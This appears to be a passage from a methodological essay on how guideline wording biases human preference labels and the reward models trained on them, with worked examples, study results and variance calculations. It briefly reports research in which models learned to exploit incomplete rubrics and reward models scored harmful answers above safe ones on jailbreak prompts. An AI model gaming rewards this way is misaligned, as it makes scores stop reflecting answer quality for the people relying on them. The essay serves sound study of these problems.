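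*Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2017) defines a test as valid for an attribute if it is true that scores on the test measure that attribute. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines measurement causally. The attribute must exist, and differences in it must cause differences in the scores. Framing bias is possible on this realist view, since bold print can change which answer raters call more accurate without changing how accurate either answer is.

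Labels can be valid in this sense and still be biased. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high still responds to temperature. Similarly, answers to "forbid" and "not allow" questions both appear to depend on the same attitude. A project therefore has to check separately how far each wording shifts the answers.

Showing that an attribute exists is also harder for helpfulness than for temperature. Suppose a company defines its helpfulness score as half accuracy, a quarter kindness and a quarter brevity. This is a formative model, in which the observations determine the construct, rather than a reflective model, in which the construct causes the observations. Borsboom (2006) criticizes personality researchers who confused the two. They obtained five components from a statistical method that only combines test scores, then described these components as biological tendencies with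 causal powers. The company would make a similar mistake if it claimed to have discovered from its score how helpful the answers really were.

It is still reasonable to treat the ingredients as matters of fact. The company chose the weights, but how long colds last does not depend on that choice. Similarly, once a government agency has defined a half bathroom, the number of half bathrooms in a house is a matter of fact. Labels can therefore be distorted even when people decided what the target would be.

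### Meaning, and what a wording gives away

One way to check whether two wordings differ in meaning is to ask people who know the subject, but have not seen the labels, to describe an item that should get different answers to the two wordings. For "Which path do you prefer?" and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", they could describe a route that collects two coins while heading away from the goal. They would struggle to find such an item for "Which is more helpful?" and "Which would you say is more helpful?"

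Readers can still misjudge how a difference in meaning affects the labels. Questions worded with "forbid" and "not allow" appear to measure the same attitude, although many readers would say that "forbid" is stronger.

Researchers can also be too quick to call wordings equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar prompts that the same people had rated for harm, then judged from the content which pairs were equivalent. On these pairs, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. A gap of 100 points is hard to defend because both requests are plainly dangerous, but a smaller gap might be reasonable because ignoring an alarm and suppressing a shutdown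 are different acts. The comparison would be more convincing if independent readers had judged the pairs without seeing the ratings.

Logically equivalent wordings, which are always true or false together, can still give people different information. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, explain that this happens because speakers do not choose their words at random. People tend to mention whatever is more frequent than they expected. In one of their experiments, people rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83% described the result by the number of black rolls if the die had one black side, but only 36% did so if it had five.

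Listeners notice this. In another experiment, people poured water from a full glass into an empty one until each was half full. They were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full when the researchers asked for "a half-empty cup" than for "a half-full cup".

A calculation with invented numbers shows why such inferences can be sound. Suppose that 50 of 100 new treatments have better survival rates than usual. Doctors describe 80% of these 50 treatments and 40% of the other 50 by their survival rate, and they describe all the remaining treatments by their mortality rate.

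| | Better than usual | Not better | Share that are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described by survival rate | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Described by mortality rate | 10 | 30 | 25% |

A patient who hears "90% survival" therefore has more reason to accept the treatment than one who hears "10% mortality", although both figures state the same fact. Two wordings are equivalent here only if they state the same fact and give raters the same relevant information.

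This makes many framing effects reasonable, but they still bias the labels. If a project assigns wordings to raters at random, the wording carries no information about the items. A rater who infers from "10% mortality" that a treatment is worse than usual is reasoning sensibly from a false clue, but her label still changes for a reason unrelated to the treatment.

A project can remove much of the clue by giving both figures and the usual rate. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study in which people valued a basketball player more highly when he "made 40% of shots" than when he "missed 60%". The effect was much smaller among people who knew basketball well, presumably because they already knew how often a typical player scores. Those same people were as susceptible to framing as everyone else on a medical question.

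Leaked information may not explain every framing effect. In one problem, people choose between saving 200 of 600 patients for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. They tend to prefer the certain option when the wording describes lives saved and the gamble when it describes deaths. Both papers leave open whether leaked information explains this change in preference.

### Whether the target came first

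When new wording changes the labels in an awkward way, researchers can always claim afterwards that they were asking for something else. Recording the definition before collecting the labels makes this excuse harder to use. The half-bathroom experiment is convincing partly because the official definition already existed, so nobody could adjust it to fit the answers.

A record shows what the author intended, but raters may have understood the wording differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a formula for what the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to measure, but people's answers moved towards a different formula.

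A late change to the guidelines does not prove bias. OpenAI's researchers revised their question about harm as they came to understand what they wanted to measure. A project that does this can record when the change was made, explain it, and have raters relabel some of the earlier items under the new wording.

### What a rater does with both answers

Kahneman suggested that the person who answered a problem should consider both versions of it and decide whether the differences justify different choices. This works well for a rater who called a long answer about antibiotics more helpful and a short one more accurate, because she can keep both labels and explain why.

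Kahneman and Tversky believed that people who notice a framing effect in their own choices wish to be consistent, but they offered only anecdotes as evidence, as McKenzie and colleagues point out. In 1993, Frisch studied people whose choices in the disease problem had changed with the wording. In one experiment, 69% of them thought both versions should be treated the same, but in another only 47% did.

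McKenzie and colleagues also describe their own then-unpublished experiments. In one, people rated the leanness of ground beef both when it was described as "85% lean" and when it was described as "15% fat", and 45% gave two different ratings. The researchers then showed participants the descriptions side by side and let them change their answers, which 15% of all participants did. Those who had originally given different ratings thought, on average, that doing so was slightly reasonable. Arguments for and against consistency hardly changed their minds.

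Many raters may therefore keep both answers even when the wordings are logically equivalent. Some will be responding to information leaked by the choice of wording, but people can also keep answers that contradict each other, as many did in the experiments on excuses. Keeping both answers therefore does not show that the answers were about different things.

A rater who notices that her labels conflict may also be wrong about why. For example, someone who learns the official definition of a half bathroom will probably withdraw her earlier count as an error, although the definition changed what she was supposed to count. Her reason is more informative than her decision to keep or withdraw a label. If she can name something that only one of the questions asked for, this is evidence that the questions measured different things. A project should ask raters about conflicts after the main labelling,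 since raters who have seen both wordings may try to make their later labels match.

### Which labels change

If a new wording changes what is being measured, labels should change mainly on items that the old and new definitions treat differently. For example, when Asirvatham and colleagues restricted the definition of "pro nature" to plants and landscapes, scores fell far more for tweets about wildlife than for tweets about plants.

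An uneven change in labels does not by itself show that a guideline changed the target, because a shifted threshold also affects some items more than others. Suppose a harsh example in a guideline makes raters equally reluctant to call any article biased. On the logistic curve from the route experiments, a one-unit shift would lower the share of "biased" labels from 50% to 27% for a doubtful article, but only from 95% to 87% for a clear one.

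A project can make the test stricter by listing in advance the items that the two definitions treat differently. It can then compare these with items that were equally doubtful under the old wording but that both definitions treat the same way. If only the listed items' labels change, a shifted threshold is unlikely to be the reason.

An even change in the labels can also result from specification. If every long answer in a batch contains a factual error, asking raters to judge accuracy instead of kindness could make them less likely to choose each one.

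Psychometricians look for similar patterns in tests. Columbia Public Health's *Differential Item Functioning* explains that an item functions differently if people from different groups who have the same ability have unequal chances of giving a particular response. For example, a maths problem told as a long story may be harder for pupils who calculate well but read slowly. Such a difference is benign if it comes from something the test is meant to measure, and adverse otherwise. The effect of slow reading is therefore benign if the school wants to know who can solve written problems, but adverse if it wants to know who can calculate.

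For labelling, groups of raters with different guidelines can replace the groups of pupils. An item functions differently if its labels differ between the guidelines by more than the general shift would predict. Benign differences correspond to specification and adverse ones to framing bias. The statistics can identify the items, but someone who knows what the project is meant to measure has to decide whether the differences are benign or adverse. *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective* suggests fitting a two-dimensional model to see which combinations of skills a test measures. A project could try this with accuracy and kindness as the dimensions of helpfulness.

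Ghafouri and colleagues recommend analysing differential item functioning because asking the same question twice cannot reveal every problem. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may give the same answers each time and so look reliable, even if the project wanted her to judge emotional support.

### Suitable labels and entitled authors

People can agree that two wordings have different targets and still disagree about which to use. The project's purpose often determines the choice, as it did for the building manager who needed verdicts on dogs and the animal shelter that needed descriptions.

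But raters may produce useful labels from a wording they misunderstood, as may have happened with "prefer to start with". Framing bias can also cancel an existing error. If raters are too fond of long answers, printing the short ones in bold might bring the labels closer to those the project was meant to collect. The bold type would still be framing bias, and it would make the labels less accurate in the next batch if the short answers there were worse.

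Standing matters most when people other than the author have a claim to decide, as with the panel of patients. Standing does not show whether labels are biased. A company free to choose its chatbot's tone could still distort the labels by printing its preferred option in bold, even if raters were only trying to apply its policy. An instruction that takes a decision away from the patients' panel may still set a clear target.

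### The cases compared

The table applies the criteria to the main comparisons in the six cases. The entries for reflection are predictions about a careful rater, not experimental results.

| Comparison | Meaning | Prior statement | Reflection | Pattern | Use | Standing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Forbid" or "not allow" | Close, but "forbid" may be stronger | No cut-off for opposition | May keep both | People stay in much the same order | Either can rank people | Researchers may choose | Mostly framing bias |
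| "Half bathroom", unexplained or explained | Same words, different definition | Yes, official definition | Withdraws the earlier count | Complicated scenarios change | Suits official statistics | Agency may define the term | Specification |
| Film question with "like" or another verb | Same task | Task did not require the word | Sees no need for the word | People copy the verb | Makes the text less varied | Researchers may set the task | Framing bias |
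| Tweet with or without a dialect note | Disputed | Purpose left open | Uncertain | No separate test on plain threats | Depends on whether intent or readers' reactions matter | Affected groups may object | Unresolved |
| Different definitions of linguistic bias | Different | Yes, preregistered | Keeps both | Unclear for people | Depends on the study | Researchers may choose | Probably specification |
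| Features or a verdict on a rule | Disputed | Rule stated, doubtful cases left open | May keep both | Usually larger changes on contested items | Features describe, verdicts enforce | Rule's author may decide | More likely specification |
| "Prefer" or "immediate outcomes" | Different | Yes, by formula | Keeps both | Answers move towards the formula | Suits an algorithm that assumes the formula | Researchers may choose | Specification |
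| Helpfulness first or truthfulness first | Different | Yes, written priorities | Keeps both | No test on the same answers | Differs between training and evaluation | OpenAI may decide for its raters | Specification |

Counting the entries in a row as votes would be a mistake. For "forbid" and "not allow", correlational evidence deserves more weight than a reader's impression that one verb is stronger, at least if the aim is to rank people by attitude. For the dialect note, deciding what the labels are for would help more than gathering more opinions about meaning.

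### Words with no settled target

Sometimes neither the guideline nor the rater has a settled target. McKenzie and colleagues argue that a rational person's preferences can be incomplete because her values may be too imprecise to rank every pair of options. Their example is someone who weights one quality between two and three times as heavily as another.

Suppose a rater weights accuracy against kindness this way. A short answer scores 5 for accuracy and 5 for kindness. A long answer scores 4 and 6, and a kinder version of it scores 4 and 7.5. Each total in the table is the accuracy score times the weight, plus the kindness score.

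| Weight of accuracy | Short answer | Long answer | Kinder long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | 19.5 |

The short answer beats the ordinary long answer at any weight from 2 to 3. If a rewording that is supposed to keep the target makes the rater choose the ordinary long answer, she has departed from her own values. But the kinder long answer beats the short one at a weight of 2 and loses to it at 3, so her values don't determine which of those two she should choose, and neither choice is an error if different wordings lead her to different answers.

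This change shows a gap in the project's guideline. Calling the change framing bias would be misleading, because there was no settled answer for the wording to distort. It is not quite specification either, unless the new wording settles the weight. The project can fill the gap by choosing a weight, or it can let raters record that they have no preference.

Having no preference between two answers is different from finding them exactly tied. If they were exactly tied, a slight improvement to either would make it the better answer. When the weight given to kindness is vague, raising the kinder answer's score from 7.5 to 7.6 still leaves the choice open. A project can distinguish the two cases by making one answer slightly kinder and checking whether raters who had no preference now choose it consistently.

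Vagueness excuses only some inconsistencies. In the example, the rater may choose either answer when the weights she accepts give different results, but not when they all give the same result. Two choices can also be acceptable separately but inconsistent together, because no single weight fits both. For instance, she might choose the long answer over the short one when the long answer scores 7.5 for kindness, and later choose the short answer when the long one scores 7.6.

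### Definitions with a loaded word

A definition can also set a clear target and steer raters at the same time. In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson described "persuasive definitions", which redirect people's approval or disapproval by giving a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotional force. Someone who defines "true culture" as imaginative sensitivity, for instance, wants the admiration people feel for culture to go to imaginative people.

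Suppose a guideline for medical chatbots says, "An answer is alarmist if it lists symptoms that would justify seeing a doctor." The long answer about antibiotics lists such symptoms, so it is alarmist by this definition. The definition is specification because it settles what raters should look for. But "alarmist" is a criticism, and some raters may refuse to apply it to a sensible warning.

To separate the word's effect from the definition's, the project can keep the definition and replace the word. One group of raters decides whether the long answer is "alarmist", and another uses the same definition to decide whether it belongs to "category K". If 60% call it alarmist and 90% put it in category K, the word has lowered the share by 30 points. To measure the definition's effect, the project can compare raters who see both "alarmist" and the definition with raters who see only the word.

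The 30 points may not all be framing bias. Raters may have ignored the stated definition and applied the ordinary meaning of "alarmist", which requires that an answer exaggerates the danger. They would then be judging exaggeration rather than the property the guidelines define. If raters reject the word for calm lists of symptoms but accept it for frightening ones, they are probably using its ordinary meaning. If they reject it about equally often for both, a general reluctance to criticize is more likely. In either case, a neutral term would work better, unless the goal is to label exaggeration.

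### Estimating both effects at once

With only one wording for each target, any difference between two targets could come from an accident of phrasing. Several paraphrases for each target make it possible to estimate how much accidents of phrasing matter:

1. Write down each target, along with some items on which the targets should lead to different labels.
2. Have several people independently write a question for each target.
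3. Ask other people, who have not seen any labels, to sort the questions by target. Rewrite any question that they put in the wrong group.
4. Assign raters to the questions at random, and compare the differences between targets with the differences between paraphrases of the same target.

Suppose a project does this for the two answers about antibiotics, with 1,000 raters for each question. The table gives invented percentages of raters who chose the long answer. The last column is the variance, the sum of the squared distances from the average divided by one less than the number of paraphrases.

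| Target | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts a worried patient | 72 | 68 | 70 | 70 | 4 |
| Helps a reader in a hurry | 58 | 50 | 54 | 54 | 16 |
| Is accurate | 42 | 34 | 38 | 38 | 16 |

The average variance between paraphrases is *W* = (4 + 16 + 16) / 3 = 12. Part of this is chance, because each percentage comes from a limited number of raters. With 1,000 raters per question, chance contributes a variance of about *E* = 2.3. The estimate for the effect of paraphrasing is therefore

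*W − E = 12 − 2.3 = 9.7*.

The three averages have a variance of *M* = (16² + 0² + 16²) / 2 = 256. Even if the targets had no effect, averages of three paraphrases would vary a little, with an expected variance of *W*/3. The estimate for the effect of the target is

*M − W/3 = 256 − 4 = 252*.

The target accounts for 252 / (252 + 9.7), or about 96%, of the variance that the wording causes. The square roots of these two variances are about 16 percentage points for the target and 3 for the paraphrase. If the averages had been 56, 54 and 52, *M* would have been 4 and the estimate for the target would have been zero, so the paraphrases alone could have explained the differences.

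The split also gives a more realistic margin of error for the 16-point difference between comfort and speed. If the project treats the 3,000 raters for each target as having all answered one question, the margin is about 2.4 points. Once it allows for differences between paraphrases, the margin is about 7 points. Adding raters would not reduce it much, but using nine paraphrases per target with the same total number of raters would reduce it to about 4 points.

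The estimated effect of phrasing includes only distortions that differ between paraphrases. If every question about comfort mentions "a worried patient" and this phrase makes raters favour long answers for reasons unrelated to comfort, the distortion raises all three percentages and looks like an effect of the target. In the notation *S(g) = T(g) + B(g)*, averaging over paraphrases removes the differences in *B* but not a bias that the paraphrases share. Using independent writers makes shared phrases less likely, and replacing a suspicious phrase in some of the questions directly tests whether it affects the labels. The opposite error can occur when a paraphrase changes the target. If one paraphrase about speed leads raters to judge which answer is shorter, the split will wrongly count this change as an effect of phrasing.

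To find out whether changing the target changes which items get high scores, a project needs to ask each question about many items, because one pair of answers can't show this. It can then check whether the item rankings differ more between questions with different targets than between paraphrases of a question with the same target.

The media bias experiment in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design, with a short and a long definition of each concept. In the analysis of linguistic bias, the concept accounts for 4.3% of the variation in people's ratings, the length of the definition for 0.6%, and differences in the effect of length between concepts for another 0.5%. The choice between short and long definitions therefore explains 1.1%, about a quarter as much as the concept. Most of the remaining 95% or so comes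 from differences between articles, differences between people and chance. Because the long definitions only extended the short ones, the two versions probably differed less than definitions by separate writers would have, so 1.1% may understate the effect of phrasing.

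## What follows for treating instruction sensitivity as noise

A reward model's input usually doesn't include the guideline its training labels were collected under. When two guidelines produce different labels, the difference therefore looks like disagreement between raters, and training treats it as random error. This does little harm if the wordings are equivalent and their effects balance out. But if the wordings set different targets, the reward model can learn a preference that no rater has under either guideline.

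### One utility for each answer

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a single number, its utility. The probability that a rater prefers item A to item B depends only on the gap between their utilities:

*P(A preferred) = logistic(u(A) − u(B))*.

This is the logistic curve from the route experiments. When A's utility is higher by 1, A gets 73% of the choices, and when it is higher by 3, A gets 95%. Adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change these percentages.

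Training searches for the utilities that make the recorded labels most probable. For a single pair with many labels, the answer is simple. If a share *s* of the raters chose A, the fitted gap is

*u(A) − u(B) = ln(s / (1 − s))*.

The model allows for raters who choose the item with the lower utility, and predicts that 27% will do so when the two utilities differ by 1. It treats a slip of the mouse, an unusual taste and a different guideline as the same kind of noise. Because utility depends only on the item, the model cannot represent an answer that is better for one question and worse for another.

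A guideline can also affect the utilities in a way that doesn't look like noise. Suppose a project changes its criterion from "helpful" to "accurate" just as it starts collecting medical questions. The reward model may then learn that people want short, plain answers about medicine, when that preference came from the new criterion.

### Pooling two questions about the same routes

The two routes from the delivery game show what pooling does. Raters who judge immediate outcomes choose route A with a probability of 0.88, and raters who judge decision-making choose it with a probability of 0.02. If a project collects equal numbers of labels with each question and does not record which was which, the share that chose A is

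*(0.88 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.45*,

and the fitted gap is

*ln(0.45 / 0.55) ≈ −0.2*.

| Labels | Share choosing A | Fitted utility gap |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate outcomes | 88% | 2 |
| Decision-making | 2% | −4 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 45% | −0.2 |

A gap of −0.2 suggests that raters hardly care which route the vehicle takes, although each group was nearly certain. Raters who were almost indifferent under both questions would have produced the same pooled labels, and collecting more pooled labels would not distinguish the two cases. Ignoring the question also makes the labels harder to predict. Always guessing B, the best strategy for someone who doesn't know the question, is right 55% of the time, while someone who knows it can guess A for outcomes and B for decisions and be right 93% of the time.

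Route A would get the higher utility if more than about 56% of the labels came from the question about outcomes. The vehicle's behaviour could then depend on how many weeks the project happened to use each version of its guideline.

These figures assume that raters follow each standard closely. In the experiment on question wording, people's answers changed much less, so pooling those labels would lose less information.

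### What a reward model recovers when the guideline is missing

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the general problem of "hidden context", which is anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or criterion. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks items by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that here is an item's average probability of winning against the other items.

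A Borda count depends on which other items are in the data. Suppose half the labels follow a guideline about accuracy, half follow one about kindness, and raters make no mistakes. The short answer about antibiotics wins on accuracy and the long one wins on kindness, so direct comparisons between them split evenly. Which of the two gets the higher utility then depends on which third answer is in the data.

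| Third answer | Order by accuracy | Order by kindness | Borda count, short | Borda count, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly kind, with many errors | Short, long, third | Long, third, short | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Curt, with one small error | Short, third, long | Long, short, third | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In the top row, the long answer always beats the third answer, while the short answer beats it only on accuracy. In the bottom row, the short answer always beats the third. Each rater's view of the short and long answers is the same in both rows. If each answer had a single utility and raters made only random errors, adding a third answer could not reverse the order of the other two.

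The theorem assumes that every pair of items is equally likely to be compared and that the model can give each item any utility. Reward models for chatbots usually compare answers to the same prompt and generalize from one prompt to another, so the theorem predicts their behaviour only approximately.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone cannot always recover the average utility across the guidelines, because each label records which item won but not by how much. They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A label from a low-income student who badly needs this information counts the same as a label from someone who finds it slightly tedious. In the route example, the average of the two gaps is (2 − 4) /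 2 = −1, which would give A a 27% chance, but the utility fitted to the pooled labels gave it 45%.

The hidden context does no such damage if it adds independent noise to each item's utility, with the same ordinary distribution for every item. The fitted ranking then agrees with the ranking by average utility. Random slips can meet this condition, but a switch from kindness to accuracy cannot, because it lowers the utility of kind answers with errors and raises that of curt, correct ones at the same time.

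The researchers also tested a real case in which the hidden variable was the question annotators were asked. They trained separate models on Anthropic's helpfulness labels, on its harmlessness labels, and on both sets combined, with nothing to show which set a label came from. They checked how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. To estimate *r²*, the share of the variation in utility that comes from the answers and not from hidden context, they also used a variant that gives each answer a range of utilities instead of one number.

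| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels | *r²* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The drop in *r²* to 0.53 shows that a project can detect a mixture of targets even if it has lost the record of them, but the drop does not identify the targets. The researchers point out that raters who interpret the same instructions differently may also be labelling by different criteria, which would lower *r²* too.

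Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its range penalizes answers whose scores differ greatly across the hidden criteria. For one version of the method, this reduced the jailbreak figure from 32.1% to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%. This caution suits conflicts between helpfulness and harm, but it would be less suitable for choosing between a kind answer and an accurate one, where neither quality is dangerous.

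### Four ways to handle the difference

A project whose labels change with the guideline has at least four options, and they rest on different assumptions.

| Treatment | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Assume random label errors | Errors are independent and balance out | The wording pushes many raters the same way, or changes the target |
| Average over equivalent paraphrases | The paraphrases share a target, and their distortions balance out | The paraphrases share a distortion, or one of them sets another target |
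| Make the guideline an input to the reward model | The dataset records the guideline, and the model uses it | The model ignores the guideline, or learns its framing bias as well |
| Discard inconsistent raters | The wordings used for the check are equivalent | The wordings differ in target, or consistent raters have misread the guideline |

Random errors weaken a preference without reversing it. Suppose 88% of raters prefer A, and every rater clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. The recorded share is then 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1, or about 80%. As long as fewer than half the clicks are wrong, A stays ahead. Such errors could not turn 88% under one question into 2% under another.

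Unlike random noise, a systematic push from the wording does not average out as more labels are collected. Suppose the true gap between a long and a short answer is −0.2, so that 45% of raters would choose the long one, and the wording adds 0.5 in its favour. The gap becomes 0.3 and the share rises to 57%. With a million labels, the estimate of that 57% would be very precise, but the reward model would still wrongly score the long answer higher.

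Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that the effects of stress and other temporary rater states average out if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but that a persistent shift in one direction remains even if the raters are independent of each other. They present this as a hypothesis, without data. Their reasoning applies at least as well to guidelines, because everyone who works on a project in the same month normally reads the same guidelines.

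Averaging over paraphrases deals with some of these pushes. If the true gap is 2, and one paraphrase adds 1 to it while another subtracts 1, the shares choosing A are 95% and 73%. Their average is 84%, which gives a fitted gap of about 1.7. Pooling makes the preference look slightly weaker than it is, but A still wins, as it always will when the pushes are equal and opposite. As with the variance split, averaging does not remove a push that all the paraphrases share.

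### Giving the reward model the guideline

The utility of an item can depend on the guideline *g* as well as on the item:

*P(A preferred under g) = logistic(u(A, g) − u(B, g))*.

The model can then store a gap of 2 between the two routes for immediate outcomes and a gap of −4 for decision-making, without either set of labels interfering with the other.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models can use information of this kind. They note that raters comparing two answers often agree only about 65% of the time, and argue that many judgements would change with the context. For instance, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking. They therefore split the task into choosing a context and judging the answers in it.

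The split also divides the possible error. For a single true context, the error in the predicted gap is at most the sum of two parts:

1. the error the model makes when it has the true context
2. the difference between its predictions for the true context and for the context it guessed.

A model that has learned both route gaps perfectly has no error of the first sort, but if it applies the wrong question, its prediction is off by 2 − (−4) = 6. A good record of the guideline shows which question applies, so there is no need to guess.

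To test the models, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in pairs. Each pair has one prompt, two answers and two contexts that call for opposite choices. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer is better if the essay should include facts about nutrition and history, and the second is better if it should consider the food industry. Each answer is better in only one of the two contexts, so a model that ignores the context can only be right half the time.

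The table shows how often each model chose correctly when the context was a short criterion or a description of the user's situation.

| Judge | Criterion | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Small reward model (7 billion parameters) | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Same model after training on such examples | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion parameters) | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
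| People, on 100 samples | 97.0% | 95.0% |

Without context, the trained model scored 51.1%. Its results with context are impressive for a small model, but the training and test examples came from the same process, which aimed for examples that are easy to judge once the context is known. The examples are also synthetic, mostly in English and limited to a single exchange, as Pitis and colleagues acknowledge. On a dataset by other researchers, context raised the trained model's accuracy from 51.7% to 78.7%, compared with 67.9% for the model before this training.

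Models sometimes ignored the context altogether. In another test, the researchers told them that the task was to find bad examples and that poor answers should get higher ratings. Without this instruction, the trained model matched people's ordinary preferences 77.2% of the time on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Reversing every verdict would have lowered this to about 23%. With the instruction, the trained model still matched those preferences 51.8% of the time, and the version without the extra training matched them 64.8% of the time. A project that adds the guideline to the input therefore needs to check that changing the guideline changes the scores.

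Later reward models accept longer and more varied instructions. *RewardAnything* (2025) defines a "principle-following" reward model, which receives a principle in plain language along with the prompt and the answers. The model is meant to work even with principles that were not in its training data. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes rewards based on a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores for each criterion.

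For the question about antibiotics, a rubric might give 3 points for correct advice on antibiotics, 3 for containing no false statement and 2 for listing symptoms that need a doctor. The short answer gets 6 points and the long one 5. If the rubric omits the criterion about false statements, the long answer wins by 5 to 3. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites research in which models learned to exploit incomplete rubrics, so a higher score did not mean a better answer. *AdaPRA* (2026) describes a system that can revise the rubrics it receives. A revision could change the target, so developers would need to keep each version of the rubric, as they would with a guideline.

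Another weakness of making the guideline an input is that the reward model learns all of the guideline's effects on the labels, including framing bias. If raters favoured short answers because one guideline printed them in bold, the model will learn that short answers are better under that guideline. One remedy is to use the target as the input and treat all paraphrases of it as interchangeable, which combines this treatment with averaging.

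Someone also has to choose a guideline when the model is in use. A developer who wants a single score can average the gaps across guidelines, but only if the gaps are on the same scale. In the delivery game, both gaps are in points, so they can be averaged. When the guidelines ask about accuracy and kindness, a larger gap on one may only mean that raters found that question easier to answer, not that the difference mattered more.

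### Ratings that may not be preferences

Discarding inconsistent raters assumes a different problem, that some ratings don't reflect any preference. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response and looked for them in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of language model replies. In 44 cases, a person had rated the same reply to the same prompt, from the same model, with scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The researchers sorted these cases by hand.

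| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example from PRISM | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view at all | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude, or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
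| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The researchers concede that their sorting depended on their own idea of what a person could plausibly care about. They also looked only at inconsistent cases, so the counts do not show how common each type is among all ratings.

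The argument that wording-driven ratings are not preferences draws on older survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions varied almost at random over time. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues reason that a genuine preference should be stable over time, stay the same under equivalent rewordings, predict what people do and fit with their related views. A rating that depends on a turn of phrase fails the rewording test, and a reward model trained on it will learn the phrase's effect as if it were a human value.

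They accept that training on choices that vary with context can be defensible, since someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for it. They also grant that a more elaborate noise model could describe most of the patterns, but they object that the four types call for different remedies, which one noise term with extra parameters would hide.

The harm ratings behind their nuclear reactor example came from a second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026). In 240 of the 673 cases (35.7%) where one person rated two similar prompts, the scores differed by at least 15 points. This figure overstates the inconsistency because the cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected different ratings for four of them. In one of those four pairs, one prompt mentions children under 12 and the other mentions teenagers.

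### How filtering raters changes the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the overall result. They measured it as follows:

1. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. The researchers kept only the themes on which all three agreed.
2. For each rater with at least five prompts in a theme, they calculated the variance of her ratings within it.
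3. They divided this by the variance to be expected if they had drawn the same number of prompts at random from all her ratings.

A ratio well below 1 means that a rater scored the prompts in a theme similarly. The average was significantly below 1, so most people's ratings had some structure. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix describes simulated panels of five raters and reports changed verdicts for 17 prompts with only the more consistent raters and 11 with only the less consistent ones, but it doesn't explain how these counts relate to the percentage.

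The result shows that the choice of raters matters, but not which verdicts are right. A rater can have a high ratio without contradicting themselves. Someone who gives five prompts about self-harm scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 may be carefully distinguishing requests for help from requests for instructions, but a rater who gives all five a score of 95 will look far more consistent. Strict raters may therefore get low ratios simply because they put nearly everything in a harmful theme near the top of the scale. If so, the filter replaces a mixed group with a stricter one, and we would expect the verdicts to change.

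*PluriHarms* found that predictions tailored to the individual rater were more accurate than predictions based on consensus. If the ratings were mostly noise, knowing who gave them would not help. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted a rater's ratio, so a project could not use them to screen out inconsistent people in advance. They leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

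### Who decides that two wordings are equivalent?

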